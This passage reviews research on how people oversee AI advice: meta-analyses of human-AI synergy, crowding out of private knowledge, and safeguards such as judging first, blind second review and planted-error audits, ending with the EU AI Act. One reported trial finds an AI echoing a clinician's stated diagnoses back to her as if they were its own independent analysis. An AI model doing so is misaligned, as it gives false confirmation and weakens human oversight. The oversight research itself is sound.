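| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

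So the average team achieved augmentation but not synergy. In the running example, the person likewise scores 70% alone and 75.4% with advice, while the AI scores 80%.

Measurement error makes the benchmark for synergy slightly too strict. Suppose a person and an AI each have a true accuracy of 75%, measured with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the higher of the two measured scores will average 76.7%, so a team that is also 75% accurate will look 1.7 points worse on average. This bias is largest when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and it can hardly explain an effect as large as −0.54.

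The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will do. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing between options, which is what most overseers do. The estimate for creative tasks comes from 34 comparisons, and the true effect could be zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no detectable difference on average.

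### Why it matters who is better

The most striking result is that the effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from one study with the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

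A rough calculation supports their suggestion. It assumes that human and AI errors were independent and that people kept every answer the AI agreed with. On those assumptions, the people judging hotel reviews chose correctly in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI, but would have been right in 69% if they had always accepted its answer. The people classifying birds chose correctly in about 86% of disagreements, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer, so they could evidently tell when to keep it and when to accept the AI's.

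But part of the split would appear without this skill. If the person in the running example takes advice at the rates found in the datasets used to test the hybrid confirmation tree, she ends up 4.6 points below the AI. If the two accuracies are swapped, she ends up at 80.0%, the same as her unaided score. Stubbornness loses her little accuracy when she is the better partner, but it doesn't produce a gain, so the +0.46 suggests that people in those experiments knew something about when to listen.

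Vaccaro and colleagues think teams might do better if each partner handled only the parts of a task it was clearly better at. Only three of the experiments tried dividing the work in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval includes zero, running from −0.42 to 0.87.

### The same score from opposite mistakes

Relying too little on an AI makes people perform worse than the AI does, but this shortfall is often cited as evidence that they defer too much. Suppose two overseers face the 1,000 invented cases of the running example, and one sticks to her own answers while the other defers to the AI.

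| | Overseer who clings | Overseer who defers |
|---|---|---|
| Both she and the AI right at first | 560 | 560 |
| Her correct answers kept when the AI is wrong, out of 140 | 140 | 0 |
| The AI's corrections accepted, out of 240 | 50 | 190 |
| Right overall | 750 | 750 |

Both overseers score 5 points higher than they would alone and 5 points lower than the AI, so they would look identical in a meta-analysis. But the first has kept every correct objection, while the second has kept none and is useless as a check on the AI.

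Counting the objections that people abandon measures the loss better than overall accuracy does, but it can exaggerate it. Suppose an overseer answers by tossing a coin. The AI errs in 200 cases, and the coin is right in 100 of them. If she then adopts all the AI's answers, a researcher will count 100 right answers that she gave up. But she was only guessing, and to keep those 100 right answers she would also have had to keep 400 wrong ones.

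A researcher has to know what information people had to tell lost knowledge from abandoned guesses. Vaccaro and colleagues compared factors such as the type of task, data, AI and participant, but not whether the participants knew something the AI did not. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about how often advice crowded out private information, though it is good evidence that teams of this period combined their judgments badly.

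### Did people have a chance to learn?

Most participants in these experiments had little time to learn when to trust the AI, whereas overseers at work may handle thousands of cases. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that received such feedback.

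| Groups | g for synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Overall, the evidence that feedback is associated with better teamwork is weak, but it is stronger where the AI gave explanations. In those groups, the data favoured models with a feedback effect over models without one by a factor of 21, and the estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, there was no sign that feedback mattered.

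Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, but the data can't establish it. None of the experiments randomly assigned who got feedback, so the experiments that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Only 24 of the 370 comparisons combined explanations with feedback. The pattern did hold when the researchers adjusted for each factor in the original meta-analysis, one at a time.

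If they are right, the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang tested people under the least favourable conditions, because it gave them explanations without feedback. An employer who tells recruiters how their decisions turned out might see less crowding out. But feedback teaches people about common cases. If an overseer's private information matters in one case in 50, it has a 55% chance of never mattering in a session of 30 cases. In that case, she would learn only that the AI is usually right. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback outside the laboratory is also late, noisy or missing. A hospital that sends a patient home on the AI's advice may never learn what happened to him.

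### Putting a value on what someone knows

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure information by how much it could improve decisions that somebody has already made. Let R(V) be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees information V and knows from past cases how V relates to the truth. If D stands for somebody's decisions, V adds to them:

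R(D and V) − R(D)

If this is close to zero, either V is useless for the task or the decisions already reflect it. If it is large, the person failed to use useful information in V. The method assumes that the information people use will eventually show up in their decisions. For example, a manager who pays attention to personality fit will treat two candidates differently if they differ only in fit.

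The same formula measures what a person adds to an AI, with her decisions as V and the AI's as D. In the running example, with one point for a right answer, the AI alone scores 0.80. Adding the person's yes or no leaves the score at 0.80, because her evidence never outweighs the AI's. The nurse whose evidence is decisive in a quarter of cases adds about 0.04, provided she says when she is sure.

The payoff affects the result. Guo and colleagues mostly score stated probabilities with the Brier score:

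payoff = 1 − (d − ω)²

Here d is the stated probability, and ω is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The AI alone scores 0.840, and the AI combined with the 70%-accurate person scores 0.857. Her agreement raises the probability that the AI is right to 90%, and her disagreement lowers it to 63%. So even if she should never overturn the AI by herself, her judgment has some value. For instance, it could be used to decide which cases go to a second overseer.

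To estimate these values, a researcher fits one statistical model that predicts the truth from the decisions alone and another that also uses V. The researcher then uses each model to choose the best action in each case, and the difference between the average payoffs is the value of V. The researcher has to test both models on cases not used to fit them, or random noise will look like information.

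### Whose information went missing

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions and revised their judgments, those judgments contained only 30%. Most of the information missing from the revised judgments was the AI's, rather than displaced human knowledge.

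People did use some clues that the AI neglected. The researchers had labels for seven features of the videos, such as blurriness and flickering faces. The AI made much better use of flickering faces than people did, but people made more use of whether the video showed someone with dark skin. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier version of the work, Guo, Wu and colleagues checked whether people relied less on that feature after seeing the AI's prediction. They found no significant change.

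This is one of the few direct tests of whether AI advice crowds out information that the AI neglects, and its result is reassuring. But it covers only one feature in one task, and the participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which probably helped them hold on to what they had noticed.

In a second application, Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' written reports with five AI models that read the same kind of chest X-ray. The reports contained information that the models lacked, and vice versa. Guo and colleagues used two blood tests as the standard of truth, whereas the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues relied on the opinions of other radiologists.

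The researchers also tested whether their measure predicts how much real people gain from an AI. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI. Participants saw six features of each house, but two were hard to interpret because they were named "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and had rescaled values. One AI used all six features, with some noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were almost identical, at 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first AI's estimates contained more information that people didn't already know.

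As the measure predicted, the first AI helped slightly more, cutting people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the second. The gap widened to 6.9 against 5.3 when the screen also highlighted the features that gave the AI information missing from people's own estimates. A standard explanation of the first AI's prediction helped no more than no explanation. It helps people to learn where the AI's evidence differs from their own, which fits the experiments in which people did better once they knew which inputs an algorithm used.

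The method is limited for studying oversight because it cannot detect knowledge that people have but don't act on. A nurse who notices that a patient is confused and approves the low ranking anyway makes the same decision as a nurse who notices nothing. The first nurse's knowledge doesn't appear in the data, so a hospital that analysed its records would conclude that she had nothing to add. Finding unused knowledge requires an experiment in which the researchers control who knows what.

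### A two-by-two test

The simplest such experiment has four groups. Half the participants get a relevant fact that the AI lacks, and some participants in each half see the AI's advice. The radiology and housing experiments both compared these four conditions.

The fact can improve accuracy less when people have advice, even if no crowding out has occurred. Good advice corrects some of the mistakes that the fact would have corrected, as happened with the photographs of houses, so the fact adds less even for someone who uses all the information perfectly.

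In an invented example, people's ordinary evidence is right 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and the private fact 85%, all independently. An ideal decision-maker would score as follows:

| | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fact | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| With the fact | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| What the fact adds | 15.0 points | 8.3 points |

The benefit falls by 6.7 points although nobody has neglected anything. The right comparison is therefore with the 8.3 points that remain available. Suppose that real participants match the ideal in the other three groups. Their accuracy with both the fact and the advice could then lead to quite different conclusions (these figures are also invented):

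| Accuracy with fact and advice | What the fact adds | Effect of advice on people who have the fact | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 8 points | +3 points | Almost nothing lost |
| 86% | 6 points | +1 point | Some knowledge lost, but the advice still helps |
| 82% | 2 points | −3 points | Most of it lost, and the advice does harm |

As the middle row shows, advice can crowd out some private information and still be worth having, so crowding out alone is not enough reason for an organisation to hide the AI's answer.

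Accuracy alone leaves the cause of a mistake uncertain. In the X-ray example, the radiologist gave her private information its full weight but went wrong by counting a shadow twice. Researchers can distinguish this mistake from underweighting private information by asking people for probabilities and measuring how far a private fact moves them. In log-odds, an independent fact should have the same weight whether or not the person has seen advice. A fact that is right 85% of the time has a weight of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. If someone who has read the AI's advice would otherwise put the chance of "yes" at 20%, such a fact pointing to yes should raise her estimate to 59%. If she goes only to 40%, she has given it a weight of 0.98, just over half the correct amount. If people without advice give the fact full weight, the shortfall is crowding out. This test works only when the fact is independent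 of the AI's evidence, because overlapping evidence should count for less.

Such experiments need roughly 1,300 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a benefit of 2 points from one of 8.3, and more if each person makes several judgments. A study that reports no crowding out may have been too small to detect it.

The test also measures only unused knowledge, because the researchers give participants the fact. They could test for unspoken knowledge by giving the fact to one member of a group and recording whether she mentions it. For ungathered knowledge, they could let people spend time or money to obtain the fact, and count how many do so with and without advice.

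### Where people may still know more

As AI improves, ordinary skill at the same task becomes less useful for correcting it. If the AI in the running example improves from 80% to 98% and the person stays at 70%, she will disagree with it in 308 cases out of 1,000 and be right in 14 of them. She should overturn it only if her evidence is more than 98% reliable. Something the patient told her might be that reliable, but her general impression of his scan would not be.

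Even so, higher test scores do not show that people have nothing left to add. Amin and colleagues distinguish the value of an AI's output by itself, which ordinary benchmarks measure, from its value when combined with what a person knows. An AI could improve greatly on benchmark cases and still lack a fact that matters in treating a particular patient.

People might retain an advantage in judging which research is worth doing, since a good answer is hard to define and slow to check. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026) with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair,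 one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, and the task is to predict which one that researcher preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and other leading models were no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would be right 77% of the time.

The details weaken this as evidence that an AI research overseer's own judgment is worth protecting. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only after discussion and only where the researcher reported strong confidence. The 77% figure comes from also keeping only pairs with a large difference in score. Replying to readers of the post announcing *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude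 that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

If an AI had talked one of these researchers out of her first impression, oversight would often have lost very little, because another expert was about as likely to disagree with that impression as to share it. Some of the disagreements arose only because one person had misread the text, which discussion could fix. The judgment that seems worth protecting is the one she still held, and felt sure of, after talking with a colleague.

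The models' low scores also have partly mundane causes. They put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs this affected. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. With so few pairs, chance alone can easily shift a score by five points.

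The benchmark scores models against human researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks for it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches, though an approach that nobody published may be either a bad idea or one that nobody thought of.

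AI does better on tests of quality. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model exceeded the human expert baseline at designing experiments. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. If that holds more widely, human reviewers of AI research should spend less of their time on its methods and more on whether it addresses the right question.

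People may also know more about their workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. An employee knows what colleagues have already tried and what a vague request usually means. The models might have failed because they lacked this knowledge or because they lacked skill. A version of the two-by-two test could separate these explanations by giving some models an employee's background knowledge and measuring how far they still fall short of the standard.

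## Procedures that keep human judgment independent

A two-by-two test can show that reviewers neglect what they know, but it doesn't prevent this. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, suggests that some professionals need help to avoid such neglect. In its experiment, radiologists read chest X-rays with varying access to an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. Without the AI, the history improved their readings most in the cases where it had most to add. When they had both the history and the AI's predictions, their readings were least accurate in those same cases.

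Good advice necessarily reduces the history's value somewhat, as it did with the photographs of houses, but the drop was about 2.6 times as large as correct reasoning would produce. The radiologists worked just as actively but paid less attention to the history. Agarwal and colleagues found no detectable loss in a similar experiment, but they averaged over all cases, which would make a loss that falls mainly on a few cases harder to detect.

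An organisation could respond with any of six safeguards. Researchers have tested some of them repeatedly and others hardly at all.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest safeguard is for the reviewer to examine the case and record her answer, her confidence and her main reasons before she sees the AI's recommendation. The software keeps her first answer even if she changes her mind. This procedure is meant to stop her knowledge from going unused. It also gives her a reason to gather evidence before the AI's answer makes the effort seem unnecessary.

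The procedure guards against anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer you see and adjust it too little. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) analyses the extreme case, in which a person chooses from an algorithm's shortlist. If the person treats the algorithm's ranking as correct and departs from it only by mistake, the pair is always less accurate than the algorithm alone. In the running example, an overseer who copies an 80%-accurate AI but slips at random in a tenth of cases is right 74% of the time.

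Real people anchor less reliably than this. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) asked 531 members of the public to estimate how likely offenders were to be rearrested. Half saw a risk tool's estimate from the start, while the others recorded their own estimate first and could then revise it. The final estimates of those who judged first were closer to the tool's, differing by an average of 13.3 percentage points compared with 16.1 for the other group. Their yes-or-no predictions were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 57.4%, and they took about a third longer to finish the task. Judging first therefore did not keep their final answers independent, but it did leave a record of what they thought before they saw the tool's estimate, which an organisation could use.

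Experts behaved differently in an experiment by Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of those who saw its answer at once reported the finding too, compared with 65% of those who had judged first. On the findings where experts usually agree, accuracy was as follows:

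| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer at once | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, these gaps could be due to chance, but they match the pattern anchoring would produce. The order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists took more care with those. Judging first did not measurably lengthen the work.

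However, the radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the AI. Their judgment stayed independent, but they gained almost nothing from an AI that was more accurate than they were. If reviewers this rarely change their answers, an organisation would do better to combine their first answers with the AI's using a set rule than to show them the advice and rely on them to use it.

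*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result. Physicians diagnosed cases while thinking aloud. Some had no AI advice, some saw it together with the clinical information, and some saw it only after making an initial diagnosis. Physicians without the advice were the least accurate, and those who saw it after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate. They also worked through the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning, and were better at telling right advice from wrong, which people in most of these experiments do poorly.

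Seeing the AI's reasoning may explain why these physicians benefited from AI advice while the veterinary radiologists ignored it. The radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score, which gave them little reason to reconsider. But reasoning also persuades people who should keep their original judgment. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, all the participants judged first, yet reading the AI's reasoning still made them use their private information less. Judging first is therefore safest when reviewers don't see the AI's argument immediately afterward, or when they have a list of the information the AI lacked.

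A trial with 70 clinicians found no advantage in judging a case before seeing the AI's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own analysis with theirs. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 points (95% interval 1 to 16). Both the clinicians and the AI worked from the same text, so the clinicians had no private information about the cases for the AI's advice to crowd out. The trial is therefore good evidence that seeing a strong AI's answer early can help when both have the same information, but little evidence about cases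 where a person knows something the AI doesn't, such as a nurse who has been to the bedside.

The trial also revealed a problem in the other direction. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the clinician went first, and the AI could read her opinion before forming its own, with 29 in which the AI went first. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a prompt that tells an AI to ask for the clinician's assessment before it begins its own analysis. An AI that has read her view may repeat it back to her, and she may take that as confirmation. The software should therefore hide her answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

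Early advice can both help and hurt teams. In *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams that received an algorithm's prediction early made better decisions because they adopted it more readily, but they also put less effort into making sense of the problem together. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made their decisions worse. In *It Depends on the Timing*, teams did better when a chatbot contributed early, and this chatbot supplied facts critical to the decision. Teams still have to reason from facts to a decision, a step that a prediction can make seem unnecessary. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but they suggest giving teams facts early and predictions late.

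### Showing evidence without the verdict

An AI's search results can be useful even if its conclusion is not. In one safeguard, the AI collects relevant material, software removes the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, and the reviewer decides from what remains. Her decision then relies on her own interpretation of the evidence, which might otherwise go unused.

Jain and colleagues tested it most thoroughly. Their fact-checking study compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about.

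| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no assistance |

Search results with selected quotations were the only assistance that helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made no difference, and neither did a debate in which raters read one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate contained twice as much text as any other assistance, so raters may have stopped reading.

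The third row shows the drawback of this safeguard. When the AI was right, people who saw its verdict got more sentences right, so an organisation that hides the verdict gives up those correct answers. An AI can also mislead through the quotations it selects, since a rater who sees five in favour of a claim may not wonder what the AI left out. And a nurse who has forgotten something that no document contains won't find a reminder in the quotations.

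The benefit also faded in a later wave of the experiment, when the accuracy of raters from the same pool without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved their work, and the full output with verdict and confidence made it worse. A display that helps new reviewers can therefore harm experienced ones, so an organisation would have to retest it as its staff improve.

A weaker variant shows people two verdicts instead of one. Xu and colleagues gave people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. But people improved by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by only 5.3 when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. They mostly adopted the AI's correct suggestions, which is useful but isn't oversight. Xu and colleagues also split each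 question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with fact-finding and long documents but didn't help with spotting deception, perhaps because the smaller questions were about what a conversation contained rather than whether the AI was being honest in it.

### Requiring effort before the advice

Psychologists call the third safeguard cognitive forcing. The software interrupts the reviewer, for example by making her wait, request the advice or answer a question before she can continue. The interruption is meant to make her think about the case instead of accepting the advice automatically.

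Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such interruptions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people tended to perform better with the systems they liked less. The interruptions also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, who may not be the reviewers most in need of help.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before they saw its draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most and added no measurable mental load. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. People thought the what-if question was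 more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) varied the interruption according to how much a person trusted the AI at that moment. Making people stop and consider the advice when their trust was high improved their decisions. When their trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not make them take good advice more seriously. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on them.

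A measure can also reduce over-reliance simply by making people reject more advice, including good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the problem, although it tested ways of presenting advice rather than cognitive forcing. The presentations changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, overriding at random would have made them three times as likely. They therefore had some skill, but not enough for an extra override to improve accuracy on average. A trial of cognitive forcing should report how often people reject right advice as well as wrong advice. In signal detection terms, the safeguard justifies the added time and annoyance if it raises d′ (how well people tell good advice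 from bad), but not if it only raises c (how readily they reject advice).

### Asking what the AI was not given

The safeguards described so far don't directly collect information that only the reviewer has. An organisation could add two steps to the review to do this. First, the software lists what the AI used in the case, such as age, pulse, temperature and previous admissions. The reviewer then enters anything she knows that isn't on the list, which answer it supports, and how she found out. Reviewers must be able to enter "nothing", or they will invent something to get past the screen.

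This addresses unspoken knowledge most directly. It may also bring unused knowledge to the reviewer's attention when it can matter, or prompt her to check something the list leaves out.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people combine their knowledge with an algorithm's better when they know its inputs, and LLM facilitators have got people to mention facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. This evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments tested the question on its own. Chen and colleagues propose an AI that asks for users' insights before it settles on a recommendation, but question whether users could put those insights into words. Their experiment also suggests that asking for a fact does not guarantee that anyone will give it enough weight.

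The question takes little time in each case, but the time adds up. Suppose it takes 20 seconds and a relevant private fact exists in one case in 50. Over 1,000 cases, reviewers would spend about five and a half hours to record at most 20 such facts, or roughly 17 minutes for each. That is little time to spend on preventing a medical error but a lot to spend on correcting the tags on a holiday photograph. The main risk is that a reviewer who has typed "nothing" 49 times will type it again out of habit.

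The software can pass facts from the reviewer's reply to the AI, but it should hold back her opinion. "The patient was confused this morning" gives the AI new evidence, whereas "I would rank him as urgent" could lead the AI to agree with her.

### A second reviewer who has seen neither answer

The hybrid confirmation tree relies on a second reviewer who sees neither the AI's answer nor the first reviewer's. Berger and colleagues found that it is more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice, but less accurate when the AI is wrong.

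When two colleagues have both seen the AI's answer, their agreement can be less reassuring than it looks. In *Who Goes First?*, agreement was 0.55 among radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately and 0.49 among those who judged first, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the agreement in the first group probably came from the AI, though a manager might take the higher figure as a sign of quality.

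The same experiment gives a reason to make second reviews automatic. Radiologists who had made their own judgment before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If second reviews happen only on request, the people with the firmest views may be the least likely to ask for one.

If second reviewers receive only disputed cases, they will know that somebody has disagreed with the AI, and may guess who is usually right. An organisation can hide this by mixing in some cases on which the first reviewer and the AI agreed. In the running example, they disagree in 380 cases and agree in 620, and both are wrong in 60 of those 620. Adding a tenth of the agreed cases requires 62 more reviews. The second reviewer would object in about 21 of them and be right in about four. The basic tree can never find those four errors, though somebody would have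 to examine all 21 objections to identify them.

The tree can also discard what only the nurse knows. It would help to give the second reviewer the nurse's observation without her ranking, so that the reviewer could weigh the observation herself. The reviewer's judgment would no longer be fully independent, because both would be wrong if the nurse had confused two patients. But losing some independence is less harmful than discarding the only evidence that contradicts the AI.

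### Withholding advice and planting errors

Even a good procedure can decay without anyone noticing, as reviewers get used to an AI that is usually right. An organisation can check by occasionally withholding the advice and by planting errors. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of fictional weapons into scans of real luggage. An audit would work like this:

1. In a small random share of ordinary cases, the software hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own.
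2. The organisation adds cases to which it already knows the right answer and the AI's answer is wrong. Reviewers see that answer in half of these cases, chosen at random, and no advice in the other half.
3. Somebody compares how often reviewers reach the right answer in the two halves, which are the arms of the experiment.
4. The software stops any planted answer before anyone can act on it, and tells the reviewer afterwards.

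Suppose reviewers get 60% of the planted cases right without advice, and the organisation wants to know if the AI's wrong answer lowers this to 45%. The number of known errors it needs in each arm is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.45. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The result is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170, and detecting a smaller fall would take a far larger audit.

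| Share of errors caught falls from 60% to | Known errors needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 40 |
| 45% | 170 |
| 50% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,530 |

A team of ten, each reviewing 100 cases a day, two of them with planted errors, would review all 340 errors in 17 working days. Each reviewer should have cases in both arms, so that differences in skill cancel out. The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, so showing everyone the same few planted cases would make the result less certain than calculated.

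An audit that waits for natural errors instead of planting them would take longer as AI improves. An AI that is wrong in 20% of cases makes 340 errors in 1,700 cases, while one that is wrong in 2% takes 17,000 cases to make as many, and somebody must establish the right answer in all of them. But planting errors among the answers of such an accurate AI could change the behaviour the audit is supposed to measure. If the organisation plants errors in another 2% of cases, reviewers see twice as many wrong answers as before and may trust the AI less. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

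A fall from 60% to 45% would not by itself prove that the advice does harm. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of ordinary cases, and its advice raises reviewers' accuracy in those cases from 70% to 85%. Per 1,000 ordinary cases, reviewers gain 120 right answers where the AI is right and lose 30 where it is wrong. The advice is then worth having unless missing an AI error is more than four times as harmful as the other mistakes. An audit therefore needs ordinary cases as well as planted errors. To test whether people are losing private information, the organisation can plant errors that only such information would reveal. For example, an actor playing a patient could mention a symptom that the AI's record omits.

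Random withholding is also the only one of these safeguards that can measure all three forms of loss. The organisation can compare how often reviewers answer correctly, open a patient's notes, visit the bedside or report something new, with and without advice. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, this kind of comparison showed that people searched less when they saw the AI's estimate. This is a sound way to measure loss, but these experiments do not test whether knowing about an audit makes reviewers more alert.

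Withholding advice lowers accuracy somewhat if reviewers never see it. In the running example, a person is right 75.4% of the time with advice and 70% without, so withholding it in 5% of 1,000 cases would add about three errors. Most of these errors can be avoided by showing her the advice after she has recorded her answer and letting her revise it, since the audit uses only her first answer.

### Choosing among the safeguards

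| Safeguard | Loss it mainly addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment first | Unused, perhaps ungathered | Several experiments with conflicting results | Up to a third more time, and people may ignore good advice |
| Show evidence without a verdict | Unused | One large set of experiments, in which the benefit faded with practice | Fewer of the AI's right answers adopted |
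| Require effort | Unused | Mixed, and dependent on the prompt and the person | Time and annoyance |
| Ask what the AI was not given | Unspoken | Indirect | A few seconds in every case, usually for nothing |
| Blind second reviewer | Unused | Simulations that used real judgments | A second judgment in up to half of cases |
| Withhold advice and plant errors | Measures all three | Sound as a measurement, untested as a protection | Hundreds of cases with known answers |

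Using all six procedures at once would be a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues found no gain from combining two prompts, and a reviewer with five screens to get through will soon click past them. On one short form, the reviewer can record a judgment and name facts that the AI lacks. Disputed cases can then get a blind second review, and audits can run in the background.

The right choice also depends on whether the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't. Showing her a strong AI's answer early may do no harm if they have both read the same text, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues. But if she has met the patient, it seems worth a minute of her time to record what she knows before she sees the AI's answer, although no trial has yet tested the whole procedure with people who have this kind of private information.

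### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, education and medicine as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

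Article 14 sets no limit on how often overseers may accept wrong advice, doesn't require them to catch any particular share of errors, and doesn't mention under-reliance. Jain and colleagues argue that effective oversight under the article requires people and AI to do better together than either does alone, but the article contains no such test. A company could plausibly satisfy the passage on automation bias with training and a clear on-screen warning, neither of which would show that its reviewers still think for themselves.

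The six safeguards go further than that passage, but none of them satisfies the whole article. Judging first helps people notice when the AI has changed their minds, and an audit would provide evidence that they can and do overrule it. Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict fits the article less easily if they never see the output they are supposed to be able to reverse. Rules that let an AI decide alone in cases where its confidence is high are even harder to reconcile with the article, unless somebody can monitor those decisions and step in.

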